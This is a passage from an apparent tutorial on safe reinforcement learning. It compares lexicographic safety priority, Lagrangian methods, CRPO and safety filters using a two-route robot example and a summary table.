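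A budget and a tolerance differ when some cost is unavoidable. If the safest policy has a cost of 0.2, no policy can meet a budget of 0.1, but a tolerance of 0.1 above that minimum permits costs up to 0.3. Skalse and colleagues consider using a tolerance an advantage when nobody knows in advance how safe an agent can be. However, a policy within the tolerance may still be too unsafe to use.

One of their algorithms applies the tolerance to actions. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimated safety is within τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest reward. This algorithm always sends the robot down the slow route when τ = 0.1 and down the fast one when τ is above 1, so it never finds the mixture. Small losses of safety can also add up over an episode to as much as τ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times the tolerance when γ = 0.99.

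Another algorithm from Skalse and colleagues trains a policy network to maximise reward while keeping safety within a tolerance of the best level found so far. It enforces this limit with Lagrange multipliers, so a strong reward can outweigh safety until the multipliers have risen. They say that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during learning.

Their tests show how strict priority can fail. In a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction on one step in ten, the safest lexicographic agent earned no reward. Crossing the grid always carried some risk, so avoiding the task may have been the safest choice. The robot with the blind corner has the same problem. With no tolerance, it stays in the depot even if the slow route earns a reward of a million.

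In a simulated traffic intersection, none of the algorithms tested learned to collide much less often than a car acting at random, but they still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A real car that failed this way would get better at reaching its destination but not at avoiding crashes. Safety had priority in the objective, but the algorithm could not find safer policies, so reward determined what it learned.

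### Replacing unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out. In the general form described by Zhou and colleagues, the agent takes its chosen action if the predicted cost Q_C(s, a) is within a limit, and otherwise takes one from a backup policy. A filter that blocks any trip over budget keeps the robot on the slow route however large the task reward is, as an almost-sure constraint does. The robot's policy may still favour the fast route, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

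Another option is to change the action as little as possible. Satija and colleagues calculate the nearest action that meets the limit as

a − λ(s) g, where λ(s) = max(0, predicted excess cost)/‖g‖²

Here g is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the action. This λ sets how far to move the action and does not depend on the task reward. The formula assumes cost changes linearly with the action, so it can be wrong when the correction is large.

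The information a filter needs about the environment depends on the rule. In an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a filter can check a limit on a robot's motor force from the action alone. To enforce a minimum distance between cars, a filter also has to predict how the cars will move. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its filter is designed for braking at 8 m/s², so it applies the brakes only when an obstacle is 25 metres away. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

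When no reliable model exists, a network can learn to predict cost from experience, but its predictions may be wrong in situations the agent has rarely met. Giving safety priority over reward also doesn't settle how to weigh one safety goal against another. Zhou and colleagues found that Recovery RL's backup policy for the four-legged robot ignored obstacles when falling over had a high weight, and collapsed in front of them when falling over had a low weight.

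### Priority still depends on measuring cost

Methods that react only to current measurements can do worse than a multiplier when accidents are rare. In the earlier example of the fast route, about 94% of batches contain no collisions, so a version of CRPO that estimates cost from one batch at a time would raise reward after most batches and lower cost after only a few. If the steps were equal in size, the robot would end up always taking the fast route, at twice the permitted collision rate. A multiplier is slow, but it adds up the evidence from earlier batches.

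Giving safety priority also doesn't help if the cost signal misses the harm. In the earlier example of three answers to a dangerous request, a filter could block the openly harmful answer, but the misjudged answer would pass because its cost score is as low as the safe answer's. The language model would then select it because its reward is higher.

Even with accurate costs, an agent may find no safe behaviour to learn from. This happened in the driving experiment when every plan in a group broke a hard rule and scored zero.

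The table shows each method's results for the two-route robot with a budget of 0.1, assuming accurate cost estimates and small updates. The middle columns give the share of fast trips after training.

| Method | Fast route earns 10 | Fast route earns 100 | Can a larger reward buy a violation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 20 | 0 | 1 | Yes, once it outweighs the penalty | The right penalty depends on the reward |
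| Learned multiplier without a cap | About 0.1 on average | About 0.1 on average | Yes, until λ catches up | Delay and oscillation |
| CPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | Only through prediction errors | Approximate updates can exceed the budget |
| Lyapunov method | 0.1 | 0.1 | Only through prediction errors | Needs a safe starting policy |
| CRPO | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | During training, if updates are large | Reacts poorly to rare costs |
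| Barrier with τ = 20 | 0.09 | 1 | Yes, once λ* exceeds τ | The penalty has a maximum |
| Objective suppression with κ = 1, w = 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes, though raising κ slightly can offset it | Weak against rare accidents |
| Lexicographic ranking of policies, tolerance 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Not in the ranking, but possibly during training | May sacrifice the task for a little safety |
| Safety filter that blocks trips over budget | 0 | 0 | Not while its predictions are correct | Needs a model of what each action will cause |
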